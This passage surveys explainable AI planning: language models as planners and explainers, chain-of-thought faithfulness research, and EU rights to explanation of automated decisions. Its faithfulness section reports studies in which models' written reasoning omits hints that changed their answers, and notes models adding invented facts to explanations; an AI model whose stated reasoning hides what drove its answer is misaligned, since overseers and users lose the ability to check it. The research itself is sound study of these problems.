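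However, people can only verify what they can see. A dispatcher across town cannot try the door as a nurse in the hall can. The rescue commander needs an explanation because only the robot can see the rubble, but this also means the commander cannot check the explanation. If the planning model is out of date, a clear explanation could make a bad plan more convincing.

Suh and colleagues cite evidence that specialists, too, can be far too confident that they understand explanation methods they helped to design. The study they cite, *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, is about a form of temporal logic, and some of the goals in the work on conflicts are written in a similar one. The tool translates these goals into plain language for lay users, who then depend on the translation being right.

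None of the planning experiments described here could have detected over-reliance, because all the explanations that participants received were correct. A researcher could test for it with the parcel robot by leaving the hall door open on some days without updating the planning model. Half the dispatchers would see the explanation "the door is locked", and the other half would see only the route. If the explanation leads to calibrated trust, the dispatchers who see it should send someone to check the door more often than those who don't. If they check less often, the explanation has made them easier to mislead.

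## 2023 to 2026: Language models as planners and as explainers

The explanations in those experiments were correct because a program had computed them from the planning model. A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It can write a plan and a fluent reason for it without computing either from an explicit model, so neither is guaranteed to be correct. This undermines the contrast between transparent planners and opaque learners that the field started from in 2017, because an opaque learner can now produce both plans and explanations.

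Researchers use language models in planning in three ways.

| Use | What the language model does for the parcel robot | What a program can check | Where an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Writes the route and a reason for it | Whether the route works, if somebody supplies a planning model | The route, the claim that it is the best, and the reason |
| Translating | Turns the request into PDDL, from which a conventional planner computes the route | Whether the route is valid and optimal in that PDDL | The facts, actions and goal in the PDDL |
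| Wording | Puts the planner's answer to "why not the hall?" into plain words | The planner's answer | The reading of the question and the wording of the answer |

### Planning without a planner

Suppose a language model plans the parcel robot's route by itself. If the model sends the robot straight through the hall, the validator VAL will reject the plan because the door is locked. If the model sends the robot for the key first, VAL will accept the plan, and the user may never learn that crossing the yard is a minute faster. If the model answers "cross the yard, because the hall floor is wet", the plan is the best one but the reason is false, and VAL will not detect this because it checks only the plan.

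For several years, language models mostly failed to find plans that worked. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show that this has changed. They wrote 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, to reduce the risk that the models had seen the answers in training. Each model received the task in PDDL and used no other software. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task, and VAL checked every plan from a language model.

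In a second round, random strings replaced all the names, so "door unlocked" might become "xq7f". This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but it removes the everyday meanings that a language model can use.

| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | Tasks solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
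| LAMA, a widely used conventional planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is small and uneven across domains. It solved 44 of the 45 Childsnack tasks, compared with 31 for the best conventional planner, but only 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Language models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats.

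In four of the eight domains, Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a well-known domain, such as the puzzle game Sokoban, even with every name scrambled. Recall of similar tasks may have helped it there. But with scrambled names it solved seven fewer tasks both in those four domains and in the other four, so recognition does not seem to account for much of its success.

These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan, but they don't show that the models plan reliably. Gemini failed on about a third of the tasks, as did the best conventional planner. When a conventional planner fails, it returns no plan, while a language model may return one that doesn't work. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* cites the same paper as evidence that language models cannot reliably plan complex tasks on their own.

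The tasks also accepted any valid plan, even if a better one existed. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method that relies on a language model alone and guarantees the best plan. If a language model writes "the yard is the best route", the user therefore has no proof of it. DeepSeek-R1 also needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, while the conventional planners ran on one processor core, often for seconds.

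Because language models sometimes produce wrong plans, researchers can use them to study misplaced trust, which earlier experiments on planning explanations could not detect. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compares people's trust in a conventional planner with their trust in a language model that may break the rules of the problem. The language model can also explain its plan, or rewrite it from a step the user chooses. The paper treats a rise in trust as a reason to train language models to explain their plans, but it is a good reason only if people trust correct plans more without also trusting incorrect ones more.

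### Translating a request into a planning model

A conventional planner can provide the missing guarantees if the language model writes the PDDL and the planner does the search. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares the two approaches on PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems. The figures below are average success rates over four task types.

| Language model | Planning by itself | Using PDDL |
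|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini-3-flash | about 97% | about 97% |

GPT-5.4 also did much better with PDDL, reaching 100% on three of the four types. For Gemini-3-flash the gap was only 0.1 percentage points, so some models no longer gain anything from PDDL on problems of this size. PlanBench is fairly easy, though. Its block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks, compared with up to 477 in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

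*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that direct planning could compete in an air-travel domain but did much worse in a block-stacking domain that required closer tracking of the state. The paper notes that the comparison is uneven, since only one approach has a planner's help.

When a language model translates a task into a planning model, the risk of error moves from the plan to the planning model. Suppose the language model omits the rule that unlocking the hall door requires the key. The planner will then send the robot from the depot to the hall and through the door without the key, and will correctly prove that this route, at a cost of 4, is optimal in the model it was given. VAL will accept the plan because it uses the same faulty model, and any method that computes explanations from that model will also miss the error. The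 mistake will be found only by someone who knows the building or when the robot gets stuck at the door.

A person who spots such a mistake can help to repair the planning model with examples. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests language models on this task. The input includes plans that should work and plans that should fail, and the repaired planning model must allow the former and rule out the latter. For the parcel robot, fetching the key and then unlocking the door should work, while unlocking it without the key should fail.

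Two repairs of equal size would achieve this. One makes the key a precondition of unlocking the door. The other makes it a precondition of walking from the depot to the hall, which is absurd. An algorithm that looks for the smallest repair ranks them equally, but a language model may have learned what keys are for and so pick the first. At the 2025 workshop on explainable planning, Nader Karimi Bavandpour and Pascal Bercher presented earlier work on such "semantically guided" repairs. The 2026 paper points out that a repair is also an explanation. Here the user would learn that the robot chose the hall because the model did not require a key.

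Another paper at the 2025 workshop, by Anthony Favier and three colleagues, also dealt with translation, in this case of users' constraints. Ordinary requests are often less strict than formal constraints. If a user writes "keep the robot out of the yard if you can" and the translation forbids the yard, the trip takes 8 minutes. If the key is also missing, the planner will report that no plan exists, although the user would have accepted a route through the yard. At the 2026 workshop, Kelsey Sikes and Sarath Sreedharan presented work on helping language models detect what users want but have not stated.

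One safeguard is to translate the formal version of a user's sentence back into plain words and show it to the user. The platform in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* does this with questions, displaying its interpretation of each one before answering. The check works only if the restatement reflects the formal version. A language model that is also given the user's original sentence might repeat what the user meant and hide a translation error.

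### Questioning a planner in plain language

The same platform is the best-tested example of using a language model to word a planner's explanations. It uses the method of finding conflicts between goals. Its designers interviewed future users at a manufacturing company and extended the method from "why not?" to other questions, such as "what if?", "can I?" and "how?".

Suppose the parcel robot has 7 minutes, and the user asks, "Could it go through the hall and still deliver on time?" One language model classifies this as a "can" question about the goal of passing through the hall. A conventional program then computes that this goal conflicts with the delivery, and another language model puts the result into words, such as "Only if you give up the delivery." None of the language models has to plan. They were all copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of the model that solved only 20 of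 the 360 planning tasks.

In a user study, 131 people recruited online planned a family's afternoon. They had 15 minutes to choose among 19 goals with 224 conflicts among them. Sixty-six could chat with the system, while the other 65 picked questions from a menu and received templated answers. Both groups had access to the same conflicts.

| | Chat | Menu and templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
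| Reached the maximum score | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

Scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but the chat group gave significantly higher ratings for helpfulness. Earlier studies had found the same mismatch between ratings and results. People who asked more questions tended to score higher in the chat group, but not in the menu group. People who use chat more may benefit more from it, but more capable participants may also have asked more questions.

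The researchers checked 100 of the chat group's questions by hand and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. Some of the failures were unnecessary requests for clarification, which do little harm. In others, the system sent a question that needed a new computation straight to the language model that words the answers. This error is more serious because the user then receives an answer that is not based on any planning.

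The study is good evidence that people like to question a planner in their own words. It did not measure whether the answers they read were correct, and the researchers had switched off the component that translates new goals.

Unlike a template, a language model might add an invented fact to the planner's answer, such as that the hall is closed for cleaning. In tests for *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people without expertise struggled to recognise invented facts in explanations. Readers can therefore easily miss errors introduced in the wording, even when the computation behind the answer is right.

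Two workshops at ICAPS 2026 took up this subject. Philip Hopkins, Stylianos Loukas Vasileiou and Sreedharan presented *Can LLMs Explain Plans Well?* at the workshop on explainable planning. At the 3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs, Paul Horn and Daniel Gnad presented a natural-language "copilot" for exploring possible plans.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many recent language models write pages of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles the record of considered alternatives that Langley and colleagues wanted from autonomous agents in 2017. MYCIN's trace was reliable because it displayed the rules the program had used. But a language model generates its chain of thought with the same network that generates the answer, and the text may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought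 faithful if it reflects that computation.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several common tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Researchers can ask for an answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same each time, it probably did not depend on the reasoning.

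Another test is to add a hint to the question. For the parcel robot, the hint could be "the porter thinks it should be the hall." If the answer changes from the yard to the hall but the reasoning mentions only distances, the reasoning has left out the hint that changed the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

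Overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on which of three methods researchers used to classify the same cases. The gap between the reasoning and the final answer was larger. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. A user who sees only the answer would therefore usually miss the hint's influence, even when the reasoning mentioned it.

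In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find routes through mazes, a task much closer to planning than answering multiple-choice questions. The training examples included complete records of searches by A*, a standard algorithm that always extends the most promising route. A program could then check every step that the trained models wrote, which is hard to do with ordinary prose.

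The models often found a correct route after an invalid search record, as if the parcel robot had recorded the desk as 5 minutes away instead of 3 and still chosen the yard. The researchers then trained other models on data that paired each maze with the search record of a different one. These models did about as well as the originals, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Further training by trial and error produced more correct routes but did not consistently make the records more valid.

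This is strong evidence that text in the form of a search record can improve a model's answers without describing how it reached them. But the models had only half a billion parameters and were trained only on mazes, so larger models trained on ordinary language may behave differently. Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote the study, argues more generally with colleagues in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that reading such text as reasoning creates false confidence.

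Other researchers are less pessimistic. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but also evidence of "performative" reasoning, where the text continues long after the model has settled on its answer. Corrêa and colleagues' results fit the first finding, since Gemini wrote much more on tasks with scrambled names. In the maze experiments, however, text length had little to do with problem difficulty.

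Researchers have also begun to examine models' internal states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares these states with the model's written reasoning, on the hypothesis that the two develop differently when the reasoning is unfaithful.

Planning has an advantage here because a language model's stated reason can be checked against the planning model, even if that reason did not influence the language model's choice. For example, "the door is locked" is true in the planning model regardless of how the language model came to write it. To find out whether the lock influenced the choice, a researcher can apply the usual test of soundness by changing the description so that the door is unlocked and asking the language model again.

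### Policies that an agent has learned

Reinforcement learning agents often learn policies in the form of neural networks. Planning researchers have become interested in explaining these policies because, like planners, they produce sequences of actions. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that sequences raise problems that don't arise when a system makes a single decision.

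*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or a single action. It includes three methods in which a planner chooses the main steps and learned policies carry them out. In a parcel robot built this way, the planner would choose to cross a yard, and a learned policy would steer around puddles. The planner's model could be used to explain why the robot crossed the yard, but not why it steered as it did.

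*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* describes a way to explain a policy without a planner. The method approximates the policy with a decision tree, which a language model uses to write an explanation. The explanation can be wrong if the tree differs from the policy or if the wording differs from the tree.

*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, tests how well language models explain the failures of learned agents. The title's question matters because a model that recognises a game may describe how players usually lose it instead of what the agent did.

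Researchers have also applied planning's contrastive questions to policies. According to the survey, reinforcement learning has few explanations that show what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Léo Saulières, who wrote the survey, also co-wrote a 2026 workshop paper on generating such alternatives from queries in temporal logic.

### Whether explicit models are still needed

The argument against explicit models is that experts have to write them. Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models can handle ordinary language, incomplete descriptions and new domains without this work. They think the question of whether language models can plan is being settled, and that researchers should now ask what to build with them.

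*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* presents the opposing view, that reliability and explanation still depend on planning components whose results can be verified, with language models as assistants. Jendrik Seipp, who co-wrote the paper on frontier models, is closer to this view than that paper's title suggests. In the abstract of his 2026 talk, published by ICAPS, he calls using a language model as the planner "rarely the best choice". He prefers to have the model write parts of a conventional planner, which takes fewer resources and can preserve guarantees such as optimality.

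The strongest results for language models weaken the argument that only a conventional planner can find long plans. They do not show that explicit models are unnecessary, because each task came with a complete PDDL description, and VAL needed the same description to check the plans.

The need to explain plans is a stronger argument for using a planner. To answer "why not the hall?", a system has to show that no route through the hall takes less than 8 minutes. A language model may give the correct answer, but an optimal planner can prove it for a given planning model. The same is true of the claim that no plan exists.

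An unproven plan from a language model may still be better than none when nobody can write a planning model. If a language model can draft the planning model, people have something definite to inspect. The missing key requirement is a single line in the PDDL, and a porter could spot it if someone asked about that line in plain words.

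## 2016 to 2026: Accountability and the legal right to an explanation

A porter who spots a missing line in a robot's planning model can stop the robot from getting stuck. But if an error has already deprived someone of a job or a loan, that person needs somebody with a duty to justify the decision and put it right. Papers on explainable planning seldom did more than mention this duty in their introductions. Over the same decade, European law turned part of it into a right that people can enforce in court.

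### What data protection law provides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data in the European Union. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Four of its articles and one recital are relevant to the right to an explanation. Recitals introduce an EU law and help courts interpret its articles, but they create no duties of their own.

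| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | An organisation collects data from the person | Notice of automated decisions, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
| Article 14 | It obtains the data from somewhere else | The same |
| Article 15 | The person asks what the organisation holds and does with it | The same |
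| Article 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions |
| Recital 71 | As background to Article 22 | A mention of the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" |

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. The article does not mention an explanation.

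In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how the inputs relate to the prediction.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the regulation does not entitle people to an explanation of a particular decision. They distinguished this from an explanation of how a system works in general. For example, saying that a program assigns hospital shifts to minimise the wage bill does not explain why one nurse has to work this Saturday. Organisations must give the information required by Articles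 13 and 14 before any decision exists, so it can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter and her colleagues read it the same way. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital.

Their reading of Article 15 was the most doubtful part of their argument, because a person can use that article after a decision, when there are specific reasons to report. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

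### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

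An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least not adequately justifying its failure to do so. That ruling was final, but the court that had to enforce it did not know what the company should now do, and asked the Court of Justice. The answer, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, was that she is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her came about:

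- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible.
- If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

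A country may not set a general rule denying access whenever trade secrets are at stake. The provision at issue was Section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen.

The judgment largely settles the dispute over Article 15 against Wachter and her colleagues, because the explanation must cover the decision about the individual customer. It applies only to decisions described in Article 22, which excludes many where a person has the final say. The Court had already narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A planner's output might likewise count as an automated decision if a manager approves every rota without looking at it.

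For planning, the judgment means that a readable model is not enough of an explanation, because sending a customer PDDL files is much like sending an algorithm. A user who asks "Why not the hall?" is asking about a different plan, whereas the Court's suggestion about different personal data concerns the same procedure applied to different facts. Göbelbecker's excuses from 2010, a less familiar part of the field, are closer to this because they change the starting facts until a plan exists.

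The words "actually applied" also mean that if a satisficing planner stopped at the first acceptable allocation, the organisation would have to say so, even if a later comparison showed that no alternative was cheaper.

### The AI Act's right and its starting date

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a right to explanation in its binding text. Article 86 covers people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

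This right is broader than the one in the GDPR because it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so a hospital could not just refer a nurse to the company that sold it the planner. But the right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this list covers the uses of planning unevenly.

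| Use of a planner | Covered by Article 86? |
|---|---|
| Allocating tasks to workers by their behaviour or personal traits | Yes |
| Assigning pupils to schools | Yes |
| Dispatching ambulances or fire engines | Yes |
| Acting as a safety component in an electricity network | No, because Article 86 leaves out critical infrastructure |
| Moving pallets in a warehouse | No, because the list does not include it |

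It is uncertain whether every planner counts as an AI system under the Act. Recital 12 includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, which describes planners well. But the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude systems based on classical heuristics. Their example is a chess program that searches through moves and rates positions without learning from data, and many planners work in much the same way.

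The starting date is harder to establish than the content. The AI Act's *Article 86*, in an online edition that predates the latest amendments, gives it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The official text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the application of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the amendments do not change it, so, read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

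But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody owes an explanation yet. A worker could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right.

Another amendment helps the deployer. Under the new Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems in use before Chapter III took effect only if their design changes significantly after that date. If the date is December 2027, this exempts every system making decisions today. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The deployer's reading seems stronger, but a recital describes this grace period as a way to give providers time, so a court might decide that it does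 not limit a right against deployers. For now, someone who wants an explanation should rely on the GDPR if they can.

The EU's directive on platform work is less famous but deals with allocation more directly. It covers people who get their jobs through an app, such as couriers and drivers, and member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Workers will be able to ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system made or supported. The platform must provide a human contact to discuss the reasons and must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review.

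### Law in the introductions of planning papers

Planning researchers mentioned the law early but made little use of it. In 2017 Fox and colleagues referred to "growing legal implications" in one sentence, without naming a law. A year later Borgo and colleagues opened their paper with concerns about the transparency and accountability of AI. They wrote that the European Parliament had resolved to require AI systems to justify their decisions comprehensibly, and that the GDPR referred to a "right to explanation".

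Both statements are stronger than the texts behind them. The Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robots and civil law asked the Commission to propose rules, but it was not binding. The right to explanation was by then publicly disputed, which Borgo and colleagues did not mention. The resolution also called for advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records what they do and the logic behind it, but the paper took up only the call for explanations.

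The method that follows this introduction is for the people who authorise a plan, whom Cashmore and colleagues called accountable, rather than the people the law protects. In the delivery example, the user who decides which trucks to use can question the plan, but the driver sent on a pointless walk has no way to object. Those who authorise a plan need to know whether it is good before they approve it, while a person with a legal complaint usually learns of the plan afterwards and cannot run the planner.

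### A Saturday night shift

Suppose a hospital's planner has to assign one nurse to intensive care on Saturday night. It counts every euro of pay as one point, adds 20 points for each shift the nurse missed in the past year, and chooses the nurse with the lowest total. Only nurses with an intensive care certificate are eligible.

| Nurse | Pay | Missed shifts | Total | Certificate in the hospital's records? |
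|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 240 | 0 | 240 | Yes |
| Eli | 240 | 3 | 300 | Yes |
| Farah | 220 | 0 | 220 | No |

The planner picks Dana, who also worked the last two Saturday nights. She believes that nurses take turns, and she knows that Farah passed the certificate last month. Because the planner uses nurses' past behaviour to allocate work, the hospital's system falls within Annex III. One night shift may not affect Dana significantly enough to give her a right to an explanation under either law, though a pattern of them might.

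A contrastive explanation for "why not Eli?" is that assigning him would carry a penalty of 300 points instead of 240. To understand the difference, Dana would have to know about Eli's absences, which are his personal data, and the hospital may have to let an authority or a court decide what she can see. The foil is often a colleague when planners allocate work, unlike in the parcel problem, where it was a corridor.

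The hospital could instead vary Dana's own data, as the Court suggested. If she had missed four shifts, her total would have been 320 and Eli would have had to work. This explanation shows her that absences count. It also encourages her to miss shifts, and anyone who knows the pay rates could work out from it that Eli has missed three.

Model reconciliation has a more serious problem here. Dana doesn't know that the planner's model has no rule about taking turns, lists Farah as uncertified, and penalises absences. Once she accepts the first two facts, Farah is ineligible and Eli costs 240, the same as Dana. No alternative looks better, so the minimal explanation leaves out the penalty for absences, which decided between her and Eli and is probably what a lawyer would ask about first.

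The correction about Farah is also false outside the model, and an execution log can help trace that error. Fox and colleagues describe such a log as pairs of observations and actions, so it would show what the planner read in Farah's file before it assigned the shift. The hospital would also need to record which version of the rules it used and who approved the rota. The log might then show that the training office had registered the certificate a week earlier, that the planner had used an old copy of the file, and that the manager had approved the rota within seconds.

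| | Dana | The rota manager | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | Learns that the alternative scored worse, perhaps without the reason | Can judge whether sparing her is worth 60 points | Can rerun a year of rotas without the penalty and count the shifts that change |
| Corrected mental model | Learns that nurses do not take turns | Discovers a rule that staff expect and the model lacks | Can compare what staff believe with the rules in use |
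| Execution log | Has evidence for an appeal, if somebody interprets it for her | Can find out how the old file came to be used | Can check that the explanation rests on the same data and rules as the decision |

Dana's best argument may be that nurses should take turns. An explanation can show her that the planner has no rule requiring this, and then someone at the hospital has to defend leaving the rule out. The explanation can't settle whether nurses should take turns, because the planner correctly followed the rules it had.

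### Whether accountability needs explanations

People can hold an organisation accountable without an explanation. If a delivery robot injures a visitor, a court can order compensation even if nobody knows why the robot swerved. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defect does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

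Testing can take the place of explanation too. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine often works this way. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades because it helped patients, without knowing how it worked.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. An organisation could commit to a rule in encrypted form and later prove that it had followed the rule, without revealing it.

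Explanations do not guarantee accountability. Even after a final ruling in her favour, the Austrian customer had to return to court to enforce her right to an explanation. A perfect explanation from Dun & Bradstreet still would not oblige the phone operator to give her a contract. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that such individual rights can give a false sense of protection, because most people lack the time and expertise to use them.

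Explaining each decision separately can also hide a pattern. Suppose night shifts pay a bonus that nurses want. The penalty for absences would then cost nurses with chronic illnesses money, month after month. Each of them could receive a true explanation of why a colleague scored better without learning that the rule disadvantages them as a group. An auditor could detect this pattern from the records of all the rotas.

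These substitutes serve different purposes from an explanation. Tests show how often a system goes wrong, but Dana wants to know whether it went wrong in her case. Compensation comes after the harm and usually requires a loss that a court can measure. Kroll's proof would show Dana that the hospital followed its rule, but not that the rule penalises absences. A person has to know what to dispute in order to contest a decision, and the Court of Justice gave this reason for requiring an explanation. An explanation designed to satisfy Dana instead of informing her would not help her contest the decision.

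In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues treat explanation as one tool for holding AI accountable, alongside statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees. They would require an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when it would be useful to know about an error, and when there is reason to suspect an error. Dana's case meets all three conditions, unlike a delivery that arrives a minute late.

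This seems right, and it makes explanation nearly necessary for an individual appeal but not for accountability in general. An appeal also needs somebody with the power to change the decision. The platform work directive provides for both, with a human contact and a deadline for a reply. The AI Act adds logs, human oversight and a right to complain to an authority, although the duties on logs and oversight are among those postponed to December 2027. It lets providers of systems that allocate work assess their own compliance without an outside body.

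Participants in the main user studies of planning explanations were not asked to contest a decision, so the studies cannot show whether an explanation would help someone in Dana's position win a justified appeal, or whether a fluent one would persuade her to drop it.

### Explanations of plans in use

The clearest example of a planning explanation tool built for practical use is Crosscheck, which Jagriti Agrawal, Amruta Yelamanchili and Steve Chien described in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020). Crosscheck displays a schedule for the Perseverance rover, explains why the scheduler left out an activity, and suggests which constraints to relax so that the activity would fit. Its users are the mission's own staff, who can change the plan. The researchers called the scheduler and Crosscheck the baseline for operational use. This is good evidence that NASA meant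 to rely on such explanations, but it doesn't show how much they improved NASA's decisions.

There is less evidence from industry. Cashmore and colleagues mention oil-well drilling but do not report that their explanations were used there. The designers of the chat system for questioning a planner interviewed staff at a manufacturing company but tested the system on people recruited online.

The Dun & Bradstreet case was about credit scores, but courts have also dealt with automated allocation. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola under the GDPR to give drivers information about automated decisions, including some that affected how rides were allocated. The ruling does not show that either company used a method from explainable planning.

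It is unclear whether any court or regulator has relied on an explanation produced by a planner. A company might use one to settle a complaint, or an inspector might ask for one during an audit, without the public learning of it. A documented case would be valuable to the field because it would show whether an explanation computed from a planning model holds up when someone with reason to doubt the model questions it.
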